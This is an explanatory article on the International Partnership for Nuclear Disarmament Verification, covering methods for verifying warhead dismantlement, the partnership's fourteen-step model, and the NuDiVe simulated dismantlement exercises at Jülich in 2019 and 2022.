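# The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification and multilateral research on verifying warhead dismantlement

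## The problem of checking a warhead that inspectors may not see

The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV) is a group of about thirty states that studies how outsiders could confirm that a country has taken its nuclear warheads apart. The US State Department launched it in December 2014 with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation that works to prevent attacks with weapons of mass destruction. Only a few of its members have nuclear weapons. No treaty requires a state to let anyone check the dismantlement of a warhead, so the partnership develops methods that a future agreement could use.

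In the partnership's work, dismantling a warhead means separating its fissile material from its conventional high explosive and putting each in its own container. The fissile material is plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Workers also remove electronics and other parts, but the definition depends only on the fissile material and the explosive. A state could still build a new warhead from the same plutonium. IPNDV's *Phase I Summary Report* (2017) acknowledges this and notes that someone would also have to verify what happens to the fissile material afterwards and look for undeclared weapons work.

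### Why treaties counted missiles

For half a century, the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, limited their arsenals through treaties that never required an inspector to prove that a particular object was a warhead. In *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the negotiators' fear of a surprise attack that would destroy their side's weapons before it could use them. A warhead in a storage bunker plays no part in such an attack, so the treaties counted missiles, submarines and bombers and assigned each a number of warheads under agreed rules. START I, signed in 1991, capped each side at 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads counted this way.

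Missiles and submarines are also much easier to count than warheads. The arms agreements of the 1970s relied entirely on satellites and other intelligence methods. Inspectors began to visit bases under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and START I included a 74-page inspection protocol, but the objects they tracked were still large, such as the first stage of a strategic missile. A warhead is far smaller and harder to track by satellite, so inspectors have to go further into places that a military would rather keep closed.

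Counting launchers leaves many warheads uncounted. Yan and Glaser (2015), in *Nuclear Warhead Verification*, expected that future treaties might limit the total number of weapons a state holds, which would require inspectors to examine individual warheads. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* adds that past treaties did not provide for formal verification of short-range, or non-strategic, warheads.

 

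New START, the last of these treaties, kept the focus on long-range delivery systems that *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes. The United States and Russia signed it in 2010. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and provided for data exchanges, notifications and on-site inspections. It expired in February 2026. Russia had proposed that both sides keep to its limits afterward, but The Washington Times (2026) reported that Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, rejected the idea. He cited China's growing arsenal, which no treaty limits, and Russia's thousands of short-range weapons, which New START did not cover. According to Mayhew and colleagues, nothing had replaced New START by April 2026.

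Verifying limits on the short-range weapons DiNanno complained about would mean checking the warheads themselves. Many of the aircraft and missiles that would deliver these weapons also carry conventional ones, so a count of launchers would reveal little about the number of nuclear warheads. Checking warheads becomes more important after deep cuts, because hiding a tenth of an arsenal of 4,000 would hardly change the balance, while hiding a tenth of an arsenal of 100 would matter much more. Once every state has promised to go to zero, one or two concealed warheads could have strategic consequences.

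### What the inspectors need and what the host must hide

Checking a warhead involves a host, the state that owns it, and inspectors from another state or an international body. The inspectors want evidence that the object is a real warhead and that the host has taken it apart. If they could open it and look, the technical side would be simple, but no state with nuclear weapons will allow that because the design is among its most closely guarded secrets.

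The difficulty remains when inspectors measure the warhead from outside. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium emit gamma rays and neutrons, which detectors can pick up from a few metres away. The other parts of the warhead alter this radiation as it passes through them, so a detailed measurement can reveal clues about the internal structure. A measurement that could better convince the inspectors is also likely to reveal more.

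When inspectors come from countries without nuclear weapons, secrecy is also a matter of international law. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, has been in force since 1970. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. Under Article I, these five may not hand nuclear weapons to anyone and may not "in any way" assist a state without nuclear weapons to make them. Under Article II, states without nuclear weapons may not make them, or seek or receive help in making them.

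Neither article mentions inspections or design information. The partnership's experts nevertheless hold that an inspection revealing sensitive weapon details would breach Article I, and the words "in any way" make that a natural reading. If an inspector from a country without nuclear weapons learned such details, both that country and the inspected one could be violating their obligations.

The same treaty gives those countries a reason to want inspections. Article VI obliges every party to pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on nuclear disarmament, but it sets no date. Hibbs (2024) argues in *IAEA Safeguards and Nuclear Disarmament Verification* that 186 states accepted a ban on nuclear weapons for themselves partly on the understanding that disarmament would come in the long run. The United Kingdom and Norway (2010) called effective verification an important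 precondition for fulfilling the goals of Article VI. States without nuclear weapons have a strong claim to know whether dismantlement has happened, but Articles I and II limit how much anyone may show them.

The usual compromise is managed access, a set of rules that lets inspectors into a sensitive site while shielding what they may not see. For each site, the two sides negotiate in advance which rooms the inspectors may enter, what they may look at and which measurements they may take. In arms control inspections, anything the rules do not expressly allow is forbidden.

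### One container in, two containers out

Suppose the host has declared that it will dismantle one warhead. A declaration is a state's formal statement of what it has and where, which inspectors then check. The warhead arrives at the plant in a closed container, and workers take it into a room that inspectors may not enter during the work. Later, the fissile material comes out in one container and the explosive in another. The partnership's experts talked through a process of this kind in June 2017, and *Walkthrough Exercise Summary* (Dunn 2017) records which tools they would use and where they had doubts.

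The simplest way to cheat is to put something else in the container and keep the warhead. Inspectors can guard against this by measuring an attribute, a general property that an object must have to count as a warhead. In 2017 the experts worked with a threshold of more than 500 grams of either plutonium with over 90 percent plutonium-239 or uranium with over 20 percent uranium-235. They set no figure for the explosive because the limits of the detectors still needed study.

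An information barrier protects the host's secrets during this test. This equipment takes the full, secret measurement but shows the inspectors only a yes or a no, often as a green or red light.

A modern warhead holds kilograms of fissile material, so a host could pass the 500-gram threshold test with a 600-gram lump and keep the rest. If the inspectors narrow the range, they learn more about the design, and the host will object.

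Equipment can check an item by comparing it with a template, a stored measurement of a trusted warhead of the same type, and showing only whether the two match. This can take very little data. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) describes a system from Sandia, a US weapons laboratory, that sorts gamma rays into just 16 energy bands and compares the 16 resulting numbers. Pantex, the US plant that assembles and dismantles warheads, has used the system's forerunner since 1994 to confirm the identity of plutonium cores in their containers.

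The weakness of a template is that if the warhead used to make it was a fake, every matching fake will pass. Inspectors could reduce this risk by choosing the reference warhead at random from the declared stockpile. The partnership's experts also saw practical difficulties, since the detector would have to be in exactly the same place for every measurement, and the room could not change in between.

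Once the container has passed, the host might swap it for another on the way to the dismantlement room. Inspectors guard against this with a chain of custody, which means unbroken proof that nobody has exchanged or opened an item. They attach a tag that identifies the container and a seal that shows whether anyone has opened it. According to NTI's *Resource Collection*, a seal "need not prevent access", but it has to leave a permanent and unambiguous record that access occurred. Ordinary seals may be unsuitable for a warhead, because an electronic one might pass energy into the weapon, and no seal may slow down workers who have to reach the interior in an emergency.

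Tags and seals prove only that this is the same container as before. Without a measurement, inspectors could not rule out that it is empty. One participant in 2017 suggested attaching the tag much earlier, when the warhead comes off its missile, so that the container's history would be evidence of what was inside. Some researchers would go further and drop the measurement, at least at first. Under the schemes called New Court and Warhead Passport, inspectors would follow declared warheads between declared sites and make sure that none left the system. States with nuclear weapons may find this easier to accept, but inspectors could not confirm that the items are warheads or that anyone has dismantled them.

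The dismantlement room offers more chances to cheat, because the inspectors will be outside. A host could hide a spare piece of plutonium there beforehand, send it out in the container at the end, and keep the warhead's own core. It could also build a concealed exit. Before the work starts, inspectors would compare the room with its design drawings and search it with radiation and explosives detectors. This is an example of verification of absence, which means checking that a place holds no nuclear weapon or fissile material. The host may have draped secret equipment in covers, and inspectors may not touch the inner walls. In 2017 one of the technical advisers thought inspectors could still rule out hidden fissile material, but that searching for explosive would be considerably harder.

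The danger during dismantlement is diversion, the secret removal of fissile material or a component. Cameras can monitor the outer walls, and portal monitors, which are detectors at a doorway, can register radioactive material as people and equipment pass. Besides the two declared containers, several others have to leave the room, including the emptied warhead container and boxes of tools and electronics, and any of these might hold a piece of plutonium. Inspectors could check each of them, or let the two declared containers out first, search the room again, and then release the rest.

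At the exit, the host might present a container whose contents do not match its label. The inspectors would put new tags and seals on both containers and measure them. Uranium would be easier to measure than before dismantlement because the rest of the warhead would no longer surround it. If the inspectors had taken a template of the fissile material before dismantlement, the equipment could compare the two measurements and show, through an information barrier, whether they match. A match would link the plutonium coming out to the warhead that went in, which a simple attribute test cannot do.

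Verification remains weakest for the explosive. Dunn reports doubts that the detectors could show more than that a container might hold explosive. Several participants asked whether inspectors needed to confirm it at all, since the fissile material matters most. Most wanted to keep the requirement because even a possible detection adds some confidence. One suggestion was that inspectors could watch the host burn the explosive afterwards. The containers then go into storage, where seals, surveillance and repeat measurements guard against the host removing them later.

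### How much confidence this gives

The arrangement works only if both sides trust the instruments. The host fears that a device secretly records more than it shows, so it will want to certify any equipment before it is used near a warhead. The inspectors fear that the host has rigged the light to turn green whatever is in the container, so they need to authenticate the equipment before use by confirming that the result comes from a real measurement of the real object.

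Researchers are also working on zero-knowledge protocols, which would prove that an object is a warhead while revealing nothing else about it. Mayhew and colleagues consider them promising but complex, and unfamiliar to the officials who would have to negotiate their use. They describe the radiation systems for identifying warheads as somewhat mature, but as of April 2026 no inspector had used one under a treaty.

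Even if every device works, nobody outside the room sees the warhead being dismantled. For this reason IPNDV concluded that complete certainty about diversion is impossible. Its experts rely instead on many imperfect checks, with the strengths of one covering the gaps in another. This is reasonable to the extent that the checks fail independently. But the host owns the building, schedules the work and escorts the inspectors, so a well-planned deception might defeat several checks at once. The 2017 exercise could not settle this, because its rules assumed that the host would comply fully and set aside whether the inspectors' equipment could be trusted.

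Two earlier programmes had worked on parts of the problem. In the Trilateral Initiative (1996–2002), the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear material worldwide, developed an attribute system with information barriers for plutonium that the two countries no longer needed for weapons. In the UK–Norway Initiative, begun in 2007, a nuclear-armed state and a non-nuclear one worked out together how inspectors might follow a warhead's dismantlement without learning its secrets.

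## The founding of the partnership and its fourteen-step model, 2014–2017

The Trilateral Initiative and the UK–Norway Initiative had each involved only two governments. In the second half of 2013, officials at the US State Department began to consider a broader effort. According to IPNDV, they wanted an informal group of many countries to look for technical and procedural ways to verify nuclear disarmament.

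NTI had been working on the same problem separately. It gathered experts from several countries for a two-year study and published the results in July 2014 as a series of reports called *Innovating Verification*. The reports recommended that countries with and without nuclear weapons work together to find the gaps in existing methods and build "a global cadre of verification experts". The State Department had much the same idea, and in December 2014 it announced that the US government would lead the partnership in cooperation with NTI.

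That history largely explains why a private organisation shared the work. Former US senator Sam Nunn and the philanthropist Ted Turner had founded NTI in 2001, and by 2014 it had a circle of verification experts and a proposal. NTI's *New Reports Offer Next Steps On Verification for Nuclear Threat Reduction*, which announced the study, claimed that working on verification before any treaty existed would help to build political will. *Concepts for multilateral verification of reductions in nuclear weapons*, an article from Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT, makes a narrower argument. Technical work on the treaties banning chemical weapons and nuclear tests began many years before governments negotiated them, and DFAT credits it with making agreement much easier. These examples support the idea that preparation helps governments that already want a treaty, but they are weaker evidence that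 it makes governments want one.

NTI did much of the daily work. Its staff served as executive secretaries, surveyed the members' capabilities, assembled an online library of more than 200 documents and built the partnership's website. Canada paid for NTI's work on the June 2017 exercise and for a public guide to the dismantlement process, which NTI describes in *New Interactive Graphic Illustrates A Verifiable Path to Nuclear Weapon Dismantlement*. Governments took turns hosting the meetings. It is unclear what the partnership has cost in total, or how the State Department and NTI divided the remaining costs.

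### Plenaries, working groups and hosts

Senior officials and technical experts from the member governments meet in plenary once or twice a year to review progress and set new tasks. Working groups do the research between plenaries. In Phase I, which ran from 2015 to 2017, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom co-chaired a group on monitoring objectives, Australia and Poland led one on on-site inspections, and Sweden and the United States led one on technical challenges. Four of these six countries have no nuclear weapons. The groups wrote more than 50 working papers and produced ten final products, including a set of agreed terms and principles and a catalogue of possible detectors, tags and seals with their limitations.

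A different government hosted each of the five plenaries in this phase, which took place in Washington, Oslo, Tokyo, Abu Dhabi and Buenos Aires. In Oslo, participants toured the Norwegian institute where much of the UK–Norway work had taken place. NTI's *IPNDV Partners Meet in Abu Dhabi for Fourth Plenary* records that Frank Rose, then the US assistant secretary of state for arms control, told the meeting that the partnership had become a kind of "science diplomacy". He said it had increased technical understanding and begun to build confidence among the partners, though he was speaking for the government that led the partnership.

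The members agreed from the start not to negotiate a treaty. Rioux-Lefebvre, Newman and Bieniawski (2017), in *Progress Under the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, explain that the partnership leaves political debates about disarmament to its member states and to other forums. Its Phase I report carries a disclaimer that the conclusions belong to the experts and commit no government, legally or politically. These limits probably make it easier for governments to send experts and for the experts to speak freely.

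The survey showed that members were unevenly prepared. Most had research institutes that could contribute and laboratories that could analyse nuclear material. Few had equipment ready to monitor weapons in storage or to confirm that an object is a warhead, and there was a general shortage of tag and seal technology. Rioux-Lefebvre and colleagues found that disarmament verification was still a niche subject, particularly outside the nuclear-weapon states. They thought it especially important for other countries to work with the nuclear-weapon states, which had more experience.

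### How many members there are

Counts of the partnership's members differ mainly because only some include the Vatican as a country. *International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2024), a UN working paper by Switzerland and the United States, lists 30 countries plus the European Union. Those 30 include the Holy See, the name under which the Vatican conducts diplomacy. Hiroshima for Peace's *Verifications of Nuclear Weapons Reductions*, a Japanese review of events in 2019, gives 28 countries plus the European Union and the Vatican. If the Holy See is treated the same way in both lists, the only difference is Romania, which appears only in the 2024 list.

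Membership has grown slowly. Twenty-six states and the Holy See took part in Phase I, and Russia and China sent observers. Hungary and Nigeria later joined, bringing the number of states to 28, and Romania became the 29th.

Individual meetings usually draw fewer countries than IPNDV lists as participants. Its list for Phase I includes every country whose representatives had attended any of its activities. The plenary in Ottawa in December 2019 drew 89 representatives from 24 countries and the European Union, according to NTI's *IPNDV Phase II Concludes in Ottawa*.

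### The fourteen steps

The main product of Phase I was a model that divides the end of a warhead's life into fourteen steps. It begins when workers take the warhead off its missile or other delivery system and ends when the state reuses the nuclear material for civilian purposes or disposes of it. DFAT calls the model an analytic tool and notes that the order is not prescriptive, because each country's weapons programme is different. The experts assumed that the host would make a declaration at every step.

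Steps 1 to 5 cover the route from the military base to the dismantlement plant. Workers remove the warhead from its delivery system (step 1) and store it at the base (step 2). They then move it to a long-term storage site (step 3), store it there (step 4), and take it to the plant (step 5).

At step 1, the host could present a fake and keep the real warhead. Inspectors who see the object come off a missile have some evidence that it is a weapon, which they would lack if they first saw it in a closed container in a bunker. During storage in steps 2 and 4, the host could open the container or remove it through an unwatched exit. During transport in steps 3 and 5, the host could swap one container for another.

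The proposed checks for these five steps are general. Inspectors would track the warhead from the moment it leaves its delivery system and take measurements at suitable points to confirm that it matches its declared type or identity. They would use seals and cameras to detect tampering and check the storage buildings for hidden exits. IPNDV set these steps aside in Phase I and did not work out separate tasks for each.

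Steps 6 to 10 take place inside the plant. In step 6, the container said to hold the warhead is in temporary storage, and the risk is that it holds something else. Inspectors would check the host's records, attach tags and seals, and measure the contents from behind an information barrier. The container's mass and centre of gravity might also help confirm what is inside, but the experts thought the host would probably classify both.

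In step 7, workers take the container to the dismantlement area. For security reasons, inspectors may not watch the journey, so the host could swap the container on the way. The inspectors would depend on the tags and seals from step 6 and check them again on arrival.

Step 8 is the dismantlement itself, where the risk is diversion. Inspectors would rely on searches of the room, portal monitors and measurements at the exit. In step 9, workers move the separated components to a store in the same plant, once more out of the inspectors' sight. A second set of tags and seals, attached at the exit from the dismantlement area, protects against a swap. In step 10, the containers remain in that store. The host might try to take the material back, so inspectors would make routine and ad hoc visits and periodically repeat their measurements.

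Steps 11 to 14 follow the components after they leave the plant. Workers transport them to another site (step 11), keep them in monitored storage (step 12), and later move them to a facility that will dispose of them (step 13). The host could divert material on either journey or return it from storage to weapons use. As in the early steps, the proposed protection is to track the components with seals, surveillance and measurements.

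In step 14, the final disposal, DFAT expects the host to process the material to remove its sensitive characteristics before reusing it in civilian facilities or burying it deep underground. After processing, inspectors could no longer rely on an intact seal on the original container to trace the plutonium. They would have to track quantities of material and judge whether the host could recover it for weapons.

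There is no agreed standard for that last decision. In an article by Staley Grant of NTI, Hege Schultz Heireng of Norway's radiation and nuclear safety authority said that countries generally agree disarmament should be irreversible but need a clearer, shared understanding of what "irreversible" means. Norway had worked on the question within the partnership, and Japanese experts planned to lead a walk-through of step 14 in Phase II.

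### Why Phase I began inside the plant

At the Oslo plenary in November 2015, the members agreed that the partnership should eventually study the whole life of a nuclear weapon, but that Phase I should cover only the dismantlement of one warhead and the storage of its parts. This corresponds to steps 6 to 10 of the fourteen-step model, which IPNDV calls the Basic Dismantlement Scenario.

They chose these steps because they considered them the hardest. Many other checks in a disarmament agreement resemble what inspectors already do, such as counting declared items or sealing a store. But nobody had an established procedure for confirming that a state had dismantled a warhead in a room the inspectors could not enter. Without one, good methods for checking transport and storage would have been of limited use.

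Starting at the plant also made the problem harder than it might be in practice. The inspectors in the scenario are given a closed container whose history they do not know, so they have to determine what it holds mainly by measuring it. IPNDV suggested that monitoring the earlier and later steps might strengthen confidence in the middle ones.

A larger limitation is that all fourteen steps follow only warheads the host has declared, so a state could pass every check while keeping undeclared warheads elsewhere. The partnership's first working group concluded that dismantlement would lead to disarmament only if someone could also guarantee that no material for weapons was being produced. In Phase II, the partnership's experts began to address part of this problem by discussing how to verify the number of weapons a country holds.

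### The judgement of 2017

IPNDV published its main conclusion in November 2017. It acknowledged that "tough challenges remain" but said the available tools and inspection methods "should make possible" a system in which several countries together monitor warhead dismantlement while managing the risks to safety, security and secrecy. The wording comes almost unchanged from a one-day exercise in June 2017, in which the experts talked through steps 6 to 10.

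The reasoning behind the judgement is much stronger for some parts of the process than for others, and the experts were most confident about tracking containers and securing rooms. Inspectors of civilian nuclear sites already use many of the same tags, seals and cameras, although engineers would have to adapt them to avoid endangering a warhead or collecting secret data. The survey of members had found a shortage of such equipment, so the methods may be well established but not widely available.

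The experts identified several ways to detect plutonium in a closed container but expected less confidence in detecting uranium. The exercise's attribute test for uranium set a minimum mass and a minimum share of uranium-235. However, the technical working group's list of methods that scientists still had to develop included passive ways to measure uranium's mass and mix of isotopes in a closed container. Passive methods read only the radiation that an object gives off by itself. Active methods send radiation into the container, which raises more safety questions when there may be a weapon inside.

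Detecting the explosive was harder still. The technical group wanted a method that neither damages the container nor requires swabbing it, and no such method existed. Phase II did not quickly close this gap, and a later edition of the review by Hiroshima for Peace reports that the partnership's technology group still listed such a method as missing in 2020.

IPNDV also described information barriers as essential and said that scientists had promising concepts but needed to turn them into workable systems. The 2017 judgement is therefore best read as a forecast. The experts had found no obstacle that looked impossible to overcome, and they expected further work to deal with the known ones. NTI put this more strongly when it announced the interactive graphic, saying of verified dismantlement "yes, it is possible", but it returned to the more cautious "should" in the next lines.

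Phase I left several technical and other questions untested. The experts noted that measurement options still needed validation outside the laboratory. The exercise avoided other questions through its assumptions. According to Dunn, participants took it as given that governments had already concluded a comprehensive agreement with detailed inspection procedures, that a reliable system of records existed, and that approved and authenticated equipment was already at the plant under both sides' seals. Negotiators would have to create all of these, and each could cause a dispute.

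The participants also assumed that dismantling one weapon would take 14 working days, and the exercise covered only the first weapon. If a plant dismantled a hundred weapons one after another at that pace, the work would take 1,400 working days, or more than five years. Handling several at once would save time but require more inspectors and equipment and make it harder to track every container.

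The working groups also had not settled what should happen after an inspection. They expected inspectors and the host to record events in an agreed format, but left open how much the host could comment on the findings, how the two sides would resolve disagreements, and how the other treaty parties would decide from the reports whether a state had complied. These questions matter a great deal when all the evidence is indirect. Someone would have to decide whether a red light meant that the host had cheated, the detector had failed or the container was in the wrong position.

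### The later phases

Phase II was meant to move the work "from paper to practice". NTI's *IPNDV Phase II Summary Report* lists five practical exercises and technology demonstrations between March 2018 and December 2019. The partners cancelled the first meeting of Phase III, planned for Geneva in March 2020, because of COVID-19 and met online instead. After two years they reorganised the working groups.

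| Phase | Theme | Working groups | Main outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, 2015–2017 | A conceptual road map for verifying dismantlement | Monitoring and verification objectives; on-site inspections; technical challenges and solutions | The fourteen-step model, more than 50 working papers, ten final products and the 2017 judgement |
| II, 2018–2019 | From paper to practice | Verification of nuclear weapons declarations; verification of reductions; technologies for verification | Five exercises and demonstrations, and a toolkit of possible verification measures |
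| III, 2020–2025 (planned end) | Addressing complexities and building confidence | At first, an inspector group, a host group and a technology group; later, groups on reductions, limitations, concepts and technology | Further exercises, two scenarios about an invented nuclear-armed state and a report on the first ten years |

The members repeated their judgement after Phase II and again during Phase III. The European Leadership Network's *10 at 10* (2024), a commentary for the partnership's tenth anniversary, quotes the newer version, in which the results "should provide a path forward to multilaterally verified nuclear disarmament". This version still has the cautious "should" but is broader, because disarmament includes finding undeclared weapons and controlling new production, while the 2017 judgement covered only the dismantlement of warheads.

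It is unclear whether Phase III has formally ended. In 2024 Switzerland and the United States wrote that it would finish at the end of 2025 and that the partners hoped to launch Phase IV in early 2026, but there is no firm evidence that either happened on schedule. Other bodies continue to work on disarmament verification. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, announced in *Exploring verification pathways* (2026) that an expert panel will present six policy memos on the subject in Geneva on 10 December 2026.

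## The simulated dismantlements at Jülich, 2019 and 2022

In June 2017, experts talked through a dismantlement without having to apply seals or search rooms. Around the same time, France and Germany decided to stage one with real detectors and people playing the inspectors and hosts. They held the exercise, called NuDiVe (Nuclear Disarmament Verification), at Forschungszentrum Jülich, a German research centre, in September 2019 and again in April 2022. At the end of the 2022 exercise, the inspectors could not rule out that the host had kept something back.

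Both exercises dealt with step 8 of the fourteen-step model, the dismantlement itself. Shortly before the 2019 exercise, Alexandre Quinet of the French Ministry of the Armed Forces explained the choice to Kindler in *IPNDV Prepares for Nuclear Disarmament Verification Exercises*. He said that inspectors have to lose sight of the warhead during this step, that the host worries most about secrecy then, and that no earlier international exercise had explored it.

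### The teams and the invented state

The organisers held a dry run in June 2019 and scheduled the exercise for 23 to 27 September. *Moving From Paper To Practice In Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (Niemeyer, Geisel-Brinck and colleagues, 2020) reports that people from 11 countries played inspectors and hosts or served as evaluators. A photo caption from the news service INPS Japan gives 22 participants from 11 countries, while Global Partnership's *NuDiVe 2022 Exercise* mentions some 30 experts from 13 countries. The larger figures may include people who ran the exercise.

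The 2022 exercise took place from 4 to 8 April. It involved 24 experts from the United States, France and nine states without nuclear weapons, according to Forschungszentrum Jülich's *Focus on nuclear disarmament* (2022). The organisers planned for seven inspectors and seven hosts, according to the University of Hamburg's advance announcement, *International Exercise on Nuclear Disarmament* (2022), but pandemic travel rules forced repeated changes to the teams and only six inspectors took part. Four evaluators, from the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Sweden, watched both teams.

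The host was a fictional nuclear-weapon state, called Urania in 2019 and Ipindovia in 2022. The University of Hamburg's *Documentation of the NuDiVe 2022 exercise* describes the 2022 scenario, in which Ipindovia had 1,000 warheads and had signed a treaty requiring it to cut them to 500. The inspectors worked for a body whose staff came from states with and without nuclear weapons. The 2019 exercise simulated one of the first inspections under such a treaty. In 2022 the players assumed that inspectors had already verified several dismantlements, so the two sides trusted each other somewhat and the cameras were already on the walls.

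### The rooms, the stand-in warhead and the rules

The exercise area consisted of three rooms and a corridor in a working radiation laboratory. One room was for the dismantlement, another for measurements and the third for equipment. The inspectors' office was outside this area.

A radioactive source made from californium-252 and barium-133, with no plutonium, stood in for the warhead. It gave off radiation resembling that of about 50 grams of plutonium, a tenth of the minimum mass that the partnership's experts had used for their attribute test in 2017. There was no explosive either, and the players pretended that workers had already removed it, because the organisers had no facility where they could realistically simulate handling it. The exercises therefore did not test the detection of explosive, the weakest part of the partnership's method.

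Inspectors could not operate the equipment, so they told the hosts what to do and watched. Every inspector had at least one escort. The inspectors wore protective suits, gloves and overshoes so they could not collect radioactive particles. Under the entry rules in the University of Hamburg's *Supplement to the Documentation of the NuDiVe 2022 exercise*, a host cut the suit off each departing inspector with scissors and made sure the inspector washed their hands and left the paper towels behind.

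### One dismantlement, check by check

The University of Hamburg gives a day-by-day account of the 2022 inspection. On Wednesday, after a day and a half of training and opening talks, the inspectors examined the adhesive seals supposedly left by earlier inspectors and put new ones over possible ways out of the dismantlement room. Seals do not protect an opening that the inspectors have overlooked. They also checked the five cameras, which the organisers had arranged to film one another. This work lasted until 16:30, even though the scenario had spared them from installing the equipment.

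On Thursday morning the hosts searched the dismantlement room for hidden material under the inspectors' supervision. They used a handheld neutron detector and a Compton camera, which produces an image of where gamma rays come from. In 2019 a host had swept the walls and floor with a handheld gamma detector while an inspector gave directions, which was slower and more prone to error. The inspectors could ask the operators to point the camera at a known barium source to show that it worked. A clean image makes an exposed gamma source in the room unlikely, but heavy shielding could still hide one. The neutron sweep helps with plutonium, whose neutrons pass through lead more easily than gamma rays do, but much less with uranium, which emits few neutrons.

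The container holding the stand-in warhead then arrived and went to the measurement room, where the Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS), a template system from Sandia, compared it with an earlier template. The teams used the match only to show that nobody had swapped the item since the template was made, not to prove that it was a warhead. The evaluators noticed that the inspectors had not kept TRIS under continuous watch. They considered this more serious than a possible diversion from one warhead, because a host that had tampered with the device could fake every later dismantlement.

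The hosts moved the container into the dismantlement room and pretended to take the warhead apart, out of the inspectors' sight. A portal monitor checked people and objects on their way out. It could detect 50 grams of plutonium if there was no significant shielding, so it should catch a host carrying out an exposed warhead core. A host might still get a kilogram past it by shielding the plutonium or carrying it out in more than twenty smaller pieces, although repeated trips would risk drawing attention.

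After the dismantlement, the hosts sealed the empty warhead container and the container for other parts, and both passed the portal monitor without an alarm. The exercise left out any closer measurement of their contents, so the portal monitor was the only check for fissile material inside them.

The fissile material was supposed to get a stronger seal inside the dismantlement room, an electronic one with a loop of optical fibre that records each time someone opens it. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses the same type at civilian nuclear sites. TRIS would then make a new template of the material in its container, so that inspectors could later recognise the contents in storage. The new template could not show that the material came from the warhead, because the earlier template described the warhead before dismantlement.

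On Friday the hosts searched the dismantlement room again with the same tools. This search can show that the host did not leave material in the room to collect later, but the inspectors depend on the earlier checks to detect material that has already left.

### The container in the wrong room

The chain of custody broke on Thursday afternoon, after the dismantlement but before the fissile material was sealed. The procedures called for sealing the container of fissile material first, but the two teams agreed to deal with the other containers before it. The hosts then proposed moving the unsealed container to the equipment room because they believed that the only laptop able to operate the seal was there and had to stay connected to the cameras. A lone inspector agreed without consulting the team leader. Nobody had searched the equipment room for radioactive material or sealed its possible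 exits, because it was never meant to hold the fissile material.

The inspectors' report in the University of Hamburg supplement describes what they saw in the camera footage. The container stood alone at the back of the room, apparently against the wall, while the inspector talked with hosts in the corridor. A host came in, searched through an equipment box and left. Later, while the inspector was applying the seal, the same host leaned over the unsealed container. A second inspector arrived, sent the extra hosts out and replaced the first inspector with a new one. Then the only camera with a view of the container froze. The inspectors wrote that the blackout lasted more than 20 minutes, but the organisers wrote that it lasted a few minutes.

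The laptop used to apply the seal was a host employee's personal computer, which the inspectors had not verified, and it failed while connected to the seal. The hosts quickly brought in another unverified laptop, which showed only that the seal was closed. The evaluators pointed out that the failed laptop could have put malicious code into the seal, and that the replacement's reading could not rule this out.

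The inspectors concluded that they could not determine with confidence whether material had been diverted during the dismantlement. The host might have passed material through a hidden opening in the wall, or taken it from the container while leaning over it. Nobody had measured the cart on its own, so material could have been stuck to it. The inspectors did not want to rely on their two colleagues for the period of the blackout, because the host might have distracted, coerced or bribed them. By the time the inspectors noticed the gap in the footage, the container and cart had left the building, so they could not repeat the measurements.

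The hosts accepted part of the blame but rejected the verdict. They maintained that the inspectors had always kept the container in sight and that no material could have gone missing. They hoped the international body in the scenario would overrule the inspectors. The exercise ended before anyone played out that decision, so it did not address how treaty parties would judge an ambiguous report, a question left open in Phase I.

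### Disputes, delays and preparation

The other main dispute was over how many people could be in the rooms. A checklist written for 2022 allowed one inspector to work on the seals, while the more detailed procedures allowed two. The hosts insisted on one. The inspectors wanted two because they were overheating in their suits, with symptoms including dizziness, and because they wanted a second witness in case of a disagreement. The hosts offered to have one of their own people watch over the inspector, which would have given the inspectors no independent witness. The two sides settled on a "floating" inspector who could look after colleagues and give an opinion but do no verification work.

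The hosts did not accept any limit on their own numbers because they considered this a matter for the state that owned the plant. At one point six of them surrounded a single inspector. Some were technicians from Sandia, the Japan Atomic Energy Agency or Germany's radiation protection office, who operated the detectors and wore the same red shirts as the hosts. The University of Hamburg supplement records the evaluators' objection that, for safety reasons, no real inspectorate would send one person in alone.

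Sealing took a long time in both exercises. The 2022 inspectors sealed almost anything that looked like an opening, because nobody had told them how small a piece of material they should worry about. The evaluators suggested telling inspectors the item's general size. In a real inspection this would need care, since the dimensions of a warhead's core are secret.

The inspectors also made mistakes. They asked the hosts to copy inspection files onto a storage device the inspectors had brought, and the hosts plugged it into a computer that both sides had agreed to trust. The organisers called this a serious breach because the device could have corrupted the software. Communication also failed at times. The phone in the inspectors' office did not work at first, and the hosts gave up on their walkie-talkies and used WhatsApp.

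The organisers attributed much of the trouble in 2022 to poor preparation. Before the 2019 exercise, the teams had met several times alongside partnership meetings and gone through the documents together the day before. The pandemic prevented most of this in 2022, and the organisers expected participants to study the procedures on their own. Four of the six inspectors had little or no experience of verification. There was no dry run, and TRIS arrived with so many loose screws that the Sandia team had to reassemble it.

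Changes made after 2019 contributed too. Participants in that exercise had found the procedures too complicated, and its evaluators had recommended more flexibility. The organisers responded with the checklist and let the two teams agree on changes as they went. Inexperienced players followed the checklist without knowing the detailed procedures behind it, and they agreed to changes without seeing the consequences. The 2022 evaluators instead recommended strict adherence to the procedures and a neutral controller who could step in.

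The organisers thought the inspection might have been "a full success" with such a controller, or if they had intervened more actively themselves. They were probably right, since a controller could have stopped the hosts from moving the container. But a real inspection would have no controller, so a success achieved that way would be weaker evidence that the procedures work. Better training and a rehearsal would be fairer remedies, because a real inspectorate could provide both.

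### What a mock dismantlement can prove

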